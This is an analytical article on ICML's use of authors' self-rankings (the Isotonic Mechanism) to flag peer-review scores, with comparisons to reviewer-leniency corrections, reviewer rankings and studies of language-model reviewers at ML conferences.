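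| Reviews averaged per paper | Coin-toss ranking | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16% | −20% |
| 2 | −7% | −17% |
| 3 | +3% | −15% |

With three reviews, ranking papers by coin toss no longer helps, but a correct ranking still removes about 15% of the error. The raw scores are accurate enough that averaging them at random does as much harm as good. With a correct ranking, scores are averaged only when the reviewers have the order wrong.

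So the large reductions at ICML 2023 may be mostly due to averaging, but authors' knowledge could still be valuable in practice. The improvement in points would also be smaller at a real conference, because averaging three reviews already removes about two thirds of the noise. If an author's papers are more alike than two random papers, arbitrary rankings would do somewhat better than in the table.

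### A comparison nobody reported

Rerunning the mechanism with each author's ranking shuffled at random would settle this directly. The difference in how far the error falls with the real and the shuffled rankings would show how much the authors' knowledge contributed. Su and colleagues' paper, supplement and rejoinder don't include this test, or one that gives all of an author's papers their average score. Wang and Shi's comment doesn't include either test.

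In a test reported in the supplement, Su and colleagues reversed the rankings of some randomly chosen authors and recounted how many of the 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores had been accepted for talks. With 20% of the rankings reversed, the number fell from 32 to 26.

This is some evidence that the rankings contain information. If authors had ranked their papers arbitrarily, reversing the rankings shouldn't make the results worse on average. But six papers is a small difference, and the test doesn't show how much of the fall in squared error came from the authors' knowledge.

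Su and colleagues conclude that the rankings are "locally optimal", meaning that any change would make them less effective. Their test doesn't support such a strong claim, because it reversed the rankings, which is the most drastic change possible and predictably does harm. A small change could easily help, since co-authors often disagree about the order of two papers.

It also isn't established that better rankings always produce better scores. Su considers this intuitive but leaves it as an open question.

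### Simulated authors and reviewers

In one of Su and colleagues' simulations, authors sometimes ranked their papers in the wrong order. They ordered two papers correctly 73% of the time if the papers' true values were one point apart and 88% of the time if they were two points apart. Simple averaging reduced the squared error, measured here against the simulated true values, from 0.55 to 0.47, or by about 14%. Each of the other two strategies reduced it to 0.50, or by about 9%.

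The improvement in this simulation must come from information in the rankings, because the simulated papers differ so much that, by the formula above, random rankings would have increased the error for authors with two papers from 0.55 to about 0.80. The simulation suggests that imperfect rankings can be useful, but it assumes a correlation of about 0.5 between two reviews of the same paper, well above the ICLR estimate. Papers that are easier for reviewers to tell apart are also easier for the simulated authors to rank.

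Simple averaging has a larger advantage in this simulation than in the real data. Averaging the results from several co-authors cancelled many of the simulated authors' mistakes because those mistakes were independent, which real co-authors' mistakes probably aren't.

In another simulation, Su and colleagues gave authors perfect knowledge but made reviewers biased. Some exaggerated the difference between good and bad papers, while others understated it. The mechanism reduced the squared error by 23.5% with simple averaging, 22.7% with the greedy strategy and 18.5% with the multi-owner strategy.

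Wang and Shi also assumed that authors know the correct order of their own papers. They simulated 6,538 papers with authorship patterns similar to ICML 2023's, and reviewers who varied in harshness and consistency. Using the authors' rankings lowered the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.850 to 0.787 points, a reduction of about 14% in squared error. These figures cover all papers, including those whose scores couldn't change because their authors submitted nothing else.

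Su and colleagues also added noise to the real ICML scores by averaging each paper's randomly drawn review score with a random number from 1 to 10. This raised the raw error to 3.95, and simple averaging reduced it by 30%, to 2.76. They present this as evidence that the mechanism can cope with outliers. We would also expect this result if much of the improvement comes from averaging, which helps more when there is more noise to remove.

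### Authors who didn't answer, and rankings that didn't count

The mechanism can't change the scores of papers that nobody ranked, so the improvement across the conference would have been much smaller. If unranked papers had the same raw error as ranked ones, a reduction of 0.60 for the 39.6% of papers with a ranking would average about 0.24 across all papers, or 9% of the measured error.

Su and colleagues argue that the low response rate probably makes their estimate conservative. Authors with many papers were less likely to answer, and the mechanism reduces errors most for them. The greedy strategy reduced measured squared error by an average of 25% for authors with two to ten papers and 41% for those with more than eleven. More rankings would also let the mechanism combine the opinions of more co-authors.

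But if authors who were unsure of their rankings were less likely to answer, the missing rankings would be less accurate than those in the study. The comparison with arbitrary rankings suggests this might hardly affect the measured error when an author's papers are similar. It would matter more when the papers differ widely.

The survey's rankings also had no consequences, so we can't tell from the study how accurate the scores would be if rankings affected acceptance decisions. The total error might still fall if a professor moved a student's paper above a slightly better one. But if authors ranked their strongest papers last to raise weaker ones above the acceptance threshold, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, the adjusted scores could be less accurate than the raw ones.

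### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

In Su and colleagues' 2024 survey, 5,665 authors took part, and their rankings covered 2,184 papers. In 2025 the team invited only authors with several submissions, and the rankings covered about 26% of all papers.

They have reported these participation figures but no accuracy results for either year. Su and Su describe the ICML 2026 policy as based on three pilot studies, but the error reductions they cite all come from 2023. The estimate of 20% to 25% therefore comes from one conference, which had about a quarter as many submissions as ICML 2026.

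The 2025 data would be especially useful for a new test because the average ranked paper appears in more than two rankings: there are 3,749 rankings of 3,171 papers, and each ranking covers at least two papers. Researchers could use these overlaps to measure how much combining co-authors' rankings improves the scores, and shuffle the rankings to find out how much of the improvement depends on authors knowing which of their papers are better.

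## What other information could correct the scores?

The Isotonic Mechanism only moves points between papers by the same author. If harsh reviewers take a point off every paper an author submits, the author's ranking can't restore those points, but comparing reviewers with each other could. Conferences have also begun to experiment with reviews from language models.

### Correcting for harsh reviewers

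A conference can estimate how harsh reviewers are by comparing their scores on papers they share. Suppose Reviewer 1 gives paper A a 7 and paper B a 6, while Reviewer 2 gives B a 4 and paper C a 5. A scored two points higher than C, but Reviewer 2 also scored B two points lower than Reviewer 1 did. If Reviewer 2 is consistently two points harsher, Reviewer 1 would have given C a 7, the same as A.

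But Reviewer 2 may just have disliked B. In the 2014 NeurIPS scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated a variance of 0.24 for reviewers' leniency and 1.27 for their individual opinions. The difference between two reviewers' scores on the same paper has twice these variances, 0.48 from leniency and 2.54 from opinion. On average, only 0.48/(0.48 + 2.54), or 16%, of a gap on one shared paper comes from leniency, so the conference should raise C's score by about 0.3 points rather than 2.

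More shared papers make the estimate better, but most reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 had only four. Suppose each of those four papers has two other reviewers. On a single paper, opinions and the other reviewers' leniency add a variance of about 2.03 to the gap between this reviewer and the average of the other two. The share of the average gap that comes from the reviewer's own leniency is then

0.24 / (0.24 + 2.03/4) ≈ 0.32

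A reviewer who averages one point below the others is probably only about a third of a point harsher than usual.

NeurIPS program chairs have adjusted scores for leniency since at least 2005. John Platt, who chaired the 2006 conference, used a least-squares method that penalises large corrections. The 2013 and 2014 chairs used Bayesian versions, which start by assuming that most reviewers are close to average. Both approaches pull uncertain estimates towards zero, as in the calculation above.

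*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, whose team tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Normalisation can do harm when a reviewer's low scores reflect weak papers or a few strong opinions rather than harshness.

### When reviewers stretch the scale

Some reviewers use the whole scale and others stay near the middle. To correct for this as well, a conference needs two reviewers to have scored two of the same papers. Suppose Reviewer 1 gives two papers a 4 and a 6, and Reviewer 2 gives them a 2 and an 8. If neither makes any errors, Reviewer 2's scores are three times as spread out, and multiplying Reviewer 1's scores by three and then subtracting 10 gives Reviewer 2's. With only one paper in common, the conference couldn't tell a harsh reviewer from one who spreads scores widely.

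In *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) work out when review scores can reveal the relative quality of all the papers at a conference. They treat each reviewer as a group of one, then repeatedly merge any two groups that have reviewed at least two of the same papers. If this eventually produces a group that covers every paper, and the scores contain no noise, their method recovers the papers' relative quality exactly. Otherwise some sets of scores fit more than one answer.

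Real conferences rarely come close to meeting these conditions. If two reviewers are each assigned four papers out of tens of thousands, they will seldom have two in common unless they work in the same small field. Tan and colleagues also have a version for noisy scores. It beat plain averages, but they tested it only on synthetic data.

Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. The relationship between two reviewers' scales doesn't have to be a straight line, so one reviewer's 2 might mean the same as another's 1, while the first reviewer's 3 means the same as the other's 9. They prove that the scores still contain some information beyond their order, although many researchers had concluded that only the order is useful in this situation.

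In the simplest case, two papers are randomly assigned to two reviewers, who score one each. Neither reviewer compares the papers, so rankings can't identify the better one more reliably than a coin toss. For example, a lenient reviewer might give a 9 to the better paper or a 7 to the worse one, while a harsh reviewer might give a 3 to the better paper or a 2 to the worse one.

| Who gets the better paper | Better paper's score | Worse paper's score | Gap | Is the higher-scored paper better? |
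|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 9 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Harsh reviewer | 3 | 7 | 4 | No |

Always picking the higher-scored paper is right half the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between the two scores is larger when the higher-scored paper is the better one. This is true for any two reviewers whose difference in harshness reverses the papers' order in one of the two possible assignments, because each reviewer would give the better paper a higher score than the other paper.

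Wang and Shah therefore pick the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap. One of their formulas gives

½ × (1 + gap/(1 + gap))

The probability is 94% for a gap of 7 and 90% for a gap of 4, so the rule picks the better paper about 52% of the time. They prove that such a rule always does better than guessing, and that no rule without a random element can guarantee this.

Securing this guarantee reduces accuracy when reviewers use the scale in the same way. In a simulation with two such reviewers and no noise, picking the higher score was always right, but the randomised rule was wrong about 38% of the time. A conference would also have to tell some authors that it had used a lottery to reject their paper in favour of a lower-scored one. The result is more useful as an argument against discarding scores than as a procedure for choosing papers.

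### Reviewers' rankings

Wang and Shi propose combining reviewers' scores with their rankings, which constant harshness doesn't change. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the papers that never lose a comparison with another paper by the same reviewer, and put them in the top tier.
2. Remove those papers and repeat with the rest, to get a second tier, a third and so on.
3. Order the papers within each tier by their average scores, then apply isotonic regression to the ranking of the whole conference.
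4. Average the result with the original scores, because the reviewers' rankings may be wrong.

The tiers are coarse. In the simulation, about 1,000 of the 6,538 papers never lost a comparison. But the method covers every paper, including those whose authors submitted nothing else, and the conference can take the rankings from scores it already has.

In the simulation's base case, each reviewer's scores included a constant harshness or leniency of −2 to 2 points, plus random noise. Reviewers ranked their papers with some error, and their scores then had to agree with their rankings. The table shows the square root of the average squared error for this case and for other amounts of harshness.

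| Information used | Base case | No harshness or leniency | Harshness from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scores | 0.850 | 0.589 | 1.077 |
| With reviewers' rankings | 0.752 | 0.614 | 0.888 |
| With authors' rankings | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.984 |
| With both | 0.709 | 0.585 | 0.829 |

In the base case, reviewers' rankings reduced the squared error by 22%, authors' rankings by 14%, and the two together by 30%. But when reviewers were unbiased, their rankings made the scores less accurate, even in combination with authors' rankings. There was no harshness to correct, so fitting the scores to an imperfect ranking only added error.

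The base case probably has too much variation in harshness. Its variance is 1.33, more than five times the 0.24 that Cortes and Lawrence measured. In Wang and Shi's results, the change in squared error from using reviewers' rankings is almost linear in the variance of harshness. The change is +0.03 with no harshness, −0.16 in the base case and −0.37 in the last column, where the variance is 3. At that rate, a variance of 0.24 would give a change of almost zero.

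The simulation also overstates how much both kinds of ranking help. It assumes that authors' rankings are perfect, and it generates each reviewer's ranking independently of the errors in that reviewer's initial scores. A real reviewer who scores a paper too low because they misread it will also rank it too low, so real rankings would help less. Wang and Shi call the method a heuristic without theoretical support.

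### What an extra review is worth

A conference could instead ask more people to read each paper. The 2014 variances allow a rough comparison for a paper with three reviews.

| Method | Noise variance of the average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviews, no correction | 0.50 | |
| Leniency estimated from four papers per reviewer | 0.48 | 5% |
| Leniency known exactly | 0.42 | 16% |
| A fourth review | 0.38 | 25% |

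Adding a fourth review per paper improves scores more than even a perfect correction for reviewers' leniency, because most of the noise comes from individual opinion. But it would have required 26,600 more reviews at ICML 2026. Correcting for leniency takes no reviewer time, and its 5% gain is equivalent to about 4,000 extra reviews at a conference of that size.

Authors' rankings compare well on this measure. In the earlier calculation for an author with two papers and three reviews each, a correct ranking removed about 15% of the squared error. Getting the same reduction from reviewers would take about half an extra review per paper, while ranking the papers takes the author a few minutes. Real rankings are sometimes wrong, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

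### How well do language models predict scores and decisions?

A language model can review every paper at a conference in a day, so it could provide the extra reviews that people can't. How much these reviews would help depends on how well the model's judgments match the reviewer pool's.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers score 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The correlation between the AI and human scores was only 0.15, but Arbuzov and colleagues estimate just 0.20 between two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2026 paper. With 60 papers, the difference could easily be chance.

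The AI scores correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). This limits the value of asking for many AI reviews, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. If these correlations are right, even an unlimited number of AI reviews would raise the correlation with human scores only to about 0.21.

How closely AI scores match human scores varies greatly between models. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares three models' scores with the average human scores for 50 ICLR papers. The correlation was 0.62 for one model and about zero for another. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that a single human reviewer's scores would have a correlation of about 0.32 with the average of four others. The 0.62 is much higher, so the 50 papers may have been unusually easy to tell apart.

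Other studies test whether models can predict which papers a conference accepted. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), a model correctly predicted the decision for 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. Baumann and colleagues found a larger difference in 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71%.

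These comparisons favour human reviewers. Area chairs read the human reviews before deciding, so human scores influenced the decisions they are used to predict. At ICLR 2026, most papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews, which makes the human average less noisy. A fairer test would compare how well one AI review and one human review predict the decision of a separate committee.

Language models seem better at identifying weak papers than the best ones. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All three scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none scored papers accepted for talks significantly higher than those accepted as posters. Human reviewers did, with median scores of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. Part of that gap must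 arise because the conference used the human scores to choose the talks.

The Google model also scored papers higher than the other two, with a median of 6 for rejected papers instead of 4. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) found even larger differences on 200 articles already published in scientific and medical journals. One of four models recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Such differences matter less than those between human reviewers, because if the same model reviews every paper, its harshness lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the papers' order.

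Mistakes about particular papers are harder to correct. Hamroun inserted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, and the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

### Changing the score without changing the science

Authors can also tailor their papers to AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewritten papers contained no new results, but AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher on average. Conferences that let authors use AI to improve their writing have no rule against this.

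In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested which changes of style affect AI reviewers' judgments. They told a model to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 papers to sound more or less confident without changing the scientific content. The less confident versions had 13.6 hedging words or phrases per thousand words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones. AI reviewers consistently preferred the confident versions. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

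Many AI reviews of the same paper would share this bias, which also gives authors a reason to overstate their certainty. The Isotonic Mechanism at least has a theorem on when authors should be honest, while a model's score has no such protection.

### What conferences have tried

The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has run the largest trial of AI reviews. It added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The reviews were clearly labeled, gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewers.

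In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, especially finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to focus on minor problems and to contain technical errors of their own. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said an AI review had changed their view of the paper. AAAI didn't compare decisions with and without the AI reviews, so the trial can't show whether the reviews made decisions more accurate.

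King and Worthington (2026) report in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of journal articles were better on every measure than reviews by well-paid experts. But a review can be thorough and useful to authors even if its score is not a good guide to which of two papers to accept.

ICML 2026 tested a more limited use of language models. Its permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. Its conservative policy banned them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to the two policies. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or decisions, though reviews were 5.5–7% longer under the permissive policy.

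Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made the two groups more alike. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in ways it didn't allow. ICML hid watermarks in the papers to catch violations of the ban and, according to Baumann and colleagues, rejected 497 submissions as a result.

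Conferences still mostly treat language models as assistants. In its 2026 experiment, NeurIPS compared unassisted reviewing with open-ended and more structured help from a model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows limited help, but reviewers must disclose it and submit their own original assessment.

### Which errors can each source reduce?

| Information | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves | Tests on real reviews |
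|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency estimated from shared papers | Constant harshness or leniency | Misreadings and differences in taste | Used at NeurIPS, harmful at ICML 2012 |
| Reviewers' rankings | Harshness and differences in how reviewers spread their scores | Misreadings and differences in taste | None by Wang and Shi, who used simulations |
| An extra human review | Any error that reviewers make independently | Prejudices they share | Two-committee experiments measured the noise, not the gain |
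| An author's ranking | A wrong order among that author's papers | Errors that affect all of the author's papers equally | ICML 2023 scores |
| A language model's review | Oversights that human reviewers make | The model's own preferences, such as for confident writing | Agreement with human scores and decisions |

None of these sources removes a prejudice that the whole reviewer pool shares, because the expected review score includes it.

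Only simulations support Wang and Shi's method of combining authors' and reviewers' rankings. Su and colleagues call the preliminary results promising and suggest methods that adapt the weight given to each kind of ranking.

*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) provides more evidence on combining people with language models, using real ICLR reviews. It predicts decisions from human assessments of ten aspects of each paper, from a model's assessments, or from a mixture. Combining the model's assessments with two or three human ones predicted decisions at least as well as using all ten human ones. For ICLR 2021, a mixture with two human assessments ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 90% of the time, compared with 87% for the ten human assessments alone.

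This suggests that a model could save reviewers some work. But ranking papers by their average reviewer score did even better, at about 96%, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve on the scores conferences already have.

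## How did ICML 2026 use self-rankings, and who benefits?

ICML 2026 used authors' rankings to point area chairs to papers whose reviews might need a second look. The rankings didn't change the reviewers' scores. ICML compared each paper's raw score with a score adjusted using the rankings, told the area chair roughly how big the discrepancy was, and left the area chair to decide what to do.

### From a ranking to a flag

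Su and Su, who announced the policy as the conference's integrity chairs, describe these steps:

1. Right after the January 28 deadline for full papers, ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality and significance. Ranking was optional, and authors could declare ties.
2. Once the first reviews were in, ICML used the Isotonic Mechanism to calculate an adjusted score for each paper, averaging the results from its authors' rankings.
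3. ICML subtracted the raw score from this adjusted score, dropped the plus or minus sign, and sorted the papers into a small number of buckets by the size of the discrepancy.
4. Area chairs and senior area chairs saw each paper's bucket on OpenReview and in the spreadsheets they could download. They could re-examine the reviews or recruit an emergency reviewer, who reviews a paper at short notice.

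Su and Su don't give the number of buckets or the cutoffs between them.

Suppose Dana submits the four papers from the earlier example, A, B, C and D, with raw scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3. She ranks them A, C, B, D, so the mechanism gives B and C 5.5 each. Eli, her co-author on C, has one other paper, which scored 6. He ranks it above C, which matches the reviewers' scores, so his ranking leaves C at 4. C's third author is a student who can't rank anything because they have no other submissions. C's adjusted score is therefore 4.75, the average of 5.5 and 4, and its discrepancy is 0.75. If nobody but Dana ranked B, its discrepancy is 1.5, so B may end up in a higher bucket than C.

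Co-authors' rankings can also cancel out, because ICML averages the changes from their rankings before taking the absolute value. If Eli's other paper had scored 1 and he still ranked it above C, his ranking would lower C by 1.5 points, to 2.5. Dana's ranking raises C by 1.5 points, so C would have no discrepancy, although both authors disagree with the reviewers.

### What an area chair could do about it

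C keeps its raw score of 4 throughout. If adjusted scores decided acceptance, C would rise to 4.75 and B would fall to 5.5 without anyone rereading either paper. Under the ICML policy, somebody has to find a reason in the paper or its reviews.

An extra review changes the average very little. If C's 4 is the average of four reviews, a fifth score of 7 raises it to 4.6, and a 9 only to 5. The flag therefore matters most when it leads an area chair to discover that a reviewer misread the paper and to give that review less weight.

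Area chairs had only 11 days for emergency reviews. According to ICML's instructions, reviews were due on March 12 and the authors' response period began on March 24. Area chairs had to email potential reviewers, invite them through OpenReview, and make sure each paper had at least three high-quality reviews. If they couldn't find anyone, they could ask to review the paper themselves.

The instructions don't mention self-rankings. They advise against having five or more reviewers on a paper, because authors then have too many reviews to answer. ICML aimed for four reviewers per paper, so if a flagged paper already had four complete reviews, its area chair had a reason not to add a fifth reviewer.

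In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Mao (2026) describes being assigned 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and taking time from daily work and weekends to handle them. Mao discusses the rules on language models but not the self-ranking flags. This is one person's account, but area chairs with that many papers may have had little time to follow up on an optional signal.

### Why area chairs don't see the direction

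Su and colleagues proposed hiding the sign so that area chairs can't tell whether authors think more or less of a paper than the reviewers do. Otherwise, an area chair might treat the authors' ranking a paper last as a reason to reject it, and authors could hurt their own chances by ranking honestly.

Area chairs can sometimes guess the direction anyway. On a ten-point scale, a paper with a raw score of 9 can't have gone up by 1.5 points, so a discrepancy of that size means the authors' rankings lowered it. The mechanism pulls scores towards those of the author's other papers, so very high scores usually go down and very low ones usually go up. The direction is harder to guess for papers in the middle of the range, which include most of those near the acceptance threshold, where a biased area chair could do the most harm.

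### Which reviews are wrong?

If an author's ranking is correct, a discrepancy means that the reviewers made a mistake. If C really is at least as good as B, but reviewers scored B three points higher, their errors on the two papers must differ by at least three points. They might have scored C too low, B too high, or both. Dana's ranking flags both papers, even though reviewers may have scored one of them accurately.

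Whenever two papers' scores conflict with their author's ranking, the mechanism moves the scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so you can't tell from the ranking which set of reviews to distrust. If Dana is wrong and B really is three points better, both flags are false alarms.

The flags also miss some serious errors. Suppose Dana's papers A and C both deserve an 8, but reviewers give A an 8 and C a 4. If Dana ranks A above C, the scores for these two papers don't conflict with her ranking. Her ranking also can't show whether reviewers scored all her papers two points too low.

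### Did discrepancies identify weak reviews in 2023?

Conferences usually recruit emergency reviewers when a paper's reviewers disagree strongly or have little confidence in their reviews. NeurIPS 2023, for example, recommended an additional reviewer for each low-confidence review. Su and colleagues compared discrepancies with these two signals, using a second survey sent to ICML 2023 authors that April.

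They asked each author which paper's outcome differed most from what the author had expected, whether better or worse. They then checked how often each measure matched the author's answer.

| Paper picked by | Matches with the author's answer |
|---|---|
| Largest discrepancy | 254 of 322 (78.9%) |
| Largest variance among review scores | 162 of 322 (50.3%) |
| Lowest reviewer confidence | 136 of 322 (42.2%) |

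A random guess would be right half the time for an author with two papers and a third of the time for an author with three. The variance of the scores and the reviewers' confidence may therefore have been little better than guessing.

The comparison favours discrepancies because they are calculated from the author's own ranking. An author who ranks a paper first and then sees it get the lowest score will probably call that outcome unexpected, and the same mismatch produces a large discrepancy. The other two measures contain no information about the author's opinion. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result expected.

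The result is also about how much the reviews surprised authors, not how good the reviews were. A careful reviewer who finds a fatal error will surprise the authors at least as much as a careless one who misses the paper's point.

They also found that papers with larger discrepancies tended to have less confident reviewers and more varied scores, as we would expect if the discrepancies come partly from noisy reviewing. Confidence and variance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02, so the discrepancies seem to reflect something of both.

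A direct test would assign new reviewers to a random sample of papers and check whether the new scores were further from the original average when the discrepancy was large. Some of this effect would appear even if the rankings were meaningless, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The test would therefore need shuffled rankings for comparison, as with the accuracy results for 2023.

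### Two other ways to use the scores

In their study of ICML 2023, Su and colleagues proposed a more automatic way to assign emergency reviewers. Papers with a self-ranking would start with three reviewers and all others with four. The 30% of ranked papers with the largest discrepancies would then get two more reviewers, the next 40% would get one, and the rest would get none. On average, ranked papers would have

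3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 reviewers

This is the same as for papers without a ranking, so authors couldn't get more reviews on average by taking part. But individual papers would have between three and five reviews, and a paper whose scores agreed with its authors' rankings would have one fewer than a paper by someone who couldn't rank. Many papers would have no discrepancy between scores and rankings, so the conference would need another way to decide which of those got an extra reviewer.

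ICML 2026 let area chairs decide whether to add reviewers and announced no rule to keep the average number of reviews equal between papers with and without a self-ranking. If area chairs often acted on the flags, those with a self-ranking would have received more reviews on average.

The other proposal was to help senior area chairs supervise area chairs. Only the senior area chairs would see the adjusted scores. If an area chair recommended rejecting a paper with a high adjusted score, the senior area chair could ask them to look at it again without explaining why. The authors' opinions would not have influenced the area chair's first recommendation.

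This check would come too late for authors to reply to a new review, because area chairs and senior area chairs at ICML 2026 had from April 14 to 18 to discuss recommendations, after the author response period had ended. The policy ICML adopted flags papers before authors respond, but area chairs and senior area chairs see the same bucket, so the area chair's recommendation is no longer independent of the signal.

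### Authors who can't rank

Authors with a single paper can't submit a ranking. About three quarters of authors at ICML 2023 had only one paper, but 77.0% of papers had at least one author who could rank. Su and colleagues argue that this largely answers the objection that most authors can't take part, because the mechanism could still cover most papers.

Whether a paper is covered depends more on whether its authors belong to a productive group than on their seniority. A student whose only paper has a prolific supervisor as co-author is covered, but someone who writes a single paper alone, or with co-authors who also have only one, is not. Even the covered student has no say in the ranking. In the example, Dana and Eli determine whether the area chair sees a flag on C.

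Actual coverage is also well below 77%, because ranking is optional. The surveys produced rankings for 39.6% of papers in 2023 and about 26% in 2025. At the same rates, ICML 2026 would have rankings for between 6,900 and 10,500 of its 26,600 papers. Su and colleagues suggested notifying authors of decisions earlier if they rank their papers, but authors with one paper couldn't earn that reward.

Su and Su describe the policy as a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and leaves nobody worse off. They write that the process for papers without a ranking is the same as in previous years. That would be true if area chairs had spare time and there were plenty of emergency reviewers. But an area chair with 16 papers who spends an extra hour on a flagged one probably spends less time on the others, and an emergency reviewer who takes a flagged paper isn't available for one that is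 missing a review.

### Why longer rankings get more attention

Several commentators on the ICML 2023 study also objected that the mechanism helps authors with many papers more than those with two or three. Koyejo and Haupt worried about junior scholars and researchers at smaller institutions. Wang and Shi warned that active researchers might get better reviews while newcomers' evaluations stayed noisier. They prefer rankings by reviewers, which treat every paper the same way no matter how many papers its authors submit.

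Su and colleagues reply that critics should distinguish between the accuracy of a paper's adjusted score, its chance of getting extra attention, and its chance of being accepted. ICML uses the scores to direct attention, so a longer ranking affects acceptance only indirectly, and better accuracy neither favours nor disadvantages authors.

More accurate scores do help people who submit good papers. Suppose a conference accepts papers by average score, and the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.87 points, as in the earlier examples. A paper whose true value is half a point above the cutoff is accepted about 72% of the time, and halving the noise variance would raise that to 79%. For a paper half a point below the cutoff, the chance would fall from 28% to 21%. The objection is therefore strongest for a newcomer with one strong paper, who has a lot to lose from noise and no ranking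 to reduce it.

Attention also depends on the length of the ranking. If one author ranks *n* equally good papers, and the noise is the same as before, the chance that the mechanism changes a given paper's score is 1 − 1/*n*. This follows from the same mathematics as the error formula for equally good papers.

| Papers in the ranking | Chance that a paper has a discrepancy | Typical size of the discrepancy |
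|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.43 points |
| 4 | 75% | 0.60 points |
| 10 | 90% | 0.73 points |

(The typical size is the square root of the average squared discrepancy, including papers with none.) The reviews are equally good in all three rows. Papers from longer lists have larger discrepancies because each paper's score has more scores to conflict with. The effect would be weaker if the papers differed in quality, since their scores would conflict with a correct ranking less often.

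So if ICML used the same cutoffs for everyone, papers by prolific authors would be in the top buckets more often. Su and Su mention no correction for this, although Su and colleagues had warned against comparing discrepancies across authors. A simple correction would be to compare each discrepancy only with those from rankings of similar length.

Extra attention can hurt a group by exposing a paper that reviewers overrated, but it should also help the group get its best papers accepted. Smaller groups would get less of that help.

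Su and colleagues also argue that the 2023 results exaggerate the advantage of long rankings. The mechanism averages over all the co-authors who rank a paper, so a senior researcher's list of 15 papers counts no more than a student's list of two. But most authors didn't answer the survey, so often only one co-author had ranked a given paper. If more co-authors submitted rankings, the length of any one list would matter less. This is plausible, since authors with long lists tend to have many co-authors, but it depends on more of them taking part, and ranking is still optional.

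### Splitting long lists by topic

To reduce the advantage, Su and colleagues tested dividing prolific authors' lists into smaller blocks of papers on similar topics and running the mechanism separately on each block. For an author with four papers on language models and three on optimisation, the mechanism would then adjust scores within each topic but not between them. The table compares the measured squared error for ICML 2023 authors with the shortest and the longest rankings.

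| | Raw scores | Whole rankings | Split by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who ranked two papers | 2.55 | 2.17 (−15%) | 2.10 (−18%) |
| The two authors who ranked 17 papers | 2.16 | 1.00 (−54%) | 1.35 (−38%) |

The split roughly halves the difference between the two groups' improvements, from 39 percentage points to 20, mostly by making the scores of the most prolific authors less accurate. Across all ranked papers, the error still falls by about 21%.

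With whole rankings, the improvement grew by 1.97 percentage points for each additional paper in an author's ranking. With the split, it grew by 1.24 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Authors with more papers may still have an advantage, since there are too few long rankings to measure the trend precisely. At 1.24 points per paper, an author with 12 papers would get about 12 percentage points more improvement than an author with two.

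The split probably works because it averages each score with fewer others. The earlier calculation for arbitrary rankings of equally good papers gave an error of about 1.01 for a list of 17. Splitting that list into blocks of six, six and five, for example, raises the calculated error to about 1.33, which is again close to the reported figure, though only two authors are involved.

Splitting by topic also discards comparisons between research areas, which reviewers can rarely make. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* points out that rankings supply a limited comparison of this kind, because some authors submit papers in more than one area. For example, an author who ranks a theory paper above a more applied one with a higher score provides a little evidence that theory reviewers are harsher. The paper adds that self-rankings can't correct such differences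 across a whole conference. Authors with one paper gain nothing directly from the split.

### Results and adoption elsewhere

In May 2026, Su and colleagues wrote that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and that they expected to report findings later that year. As of late November, recent posts on the ICML blog included no results or participation figures. In September, Dudík reported results from ICML's other randomised experiment that year, on language models in reviewing.

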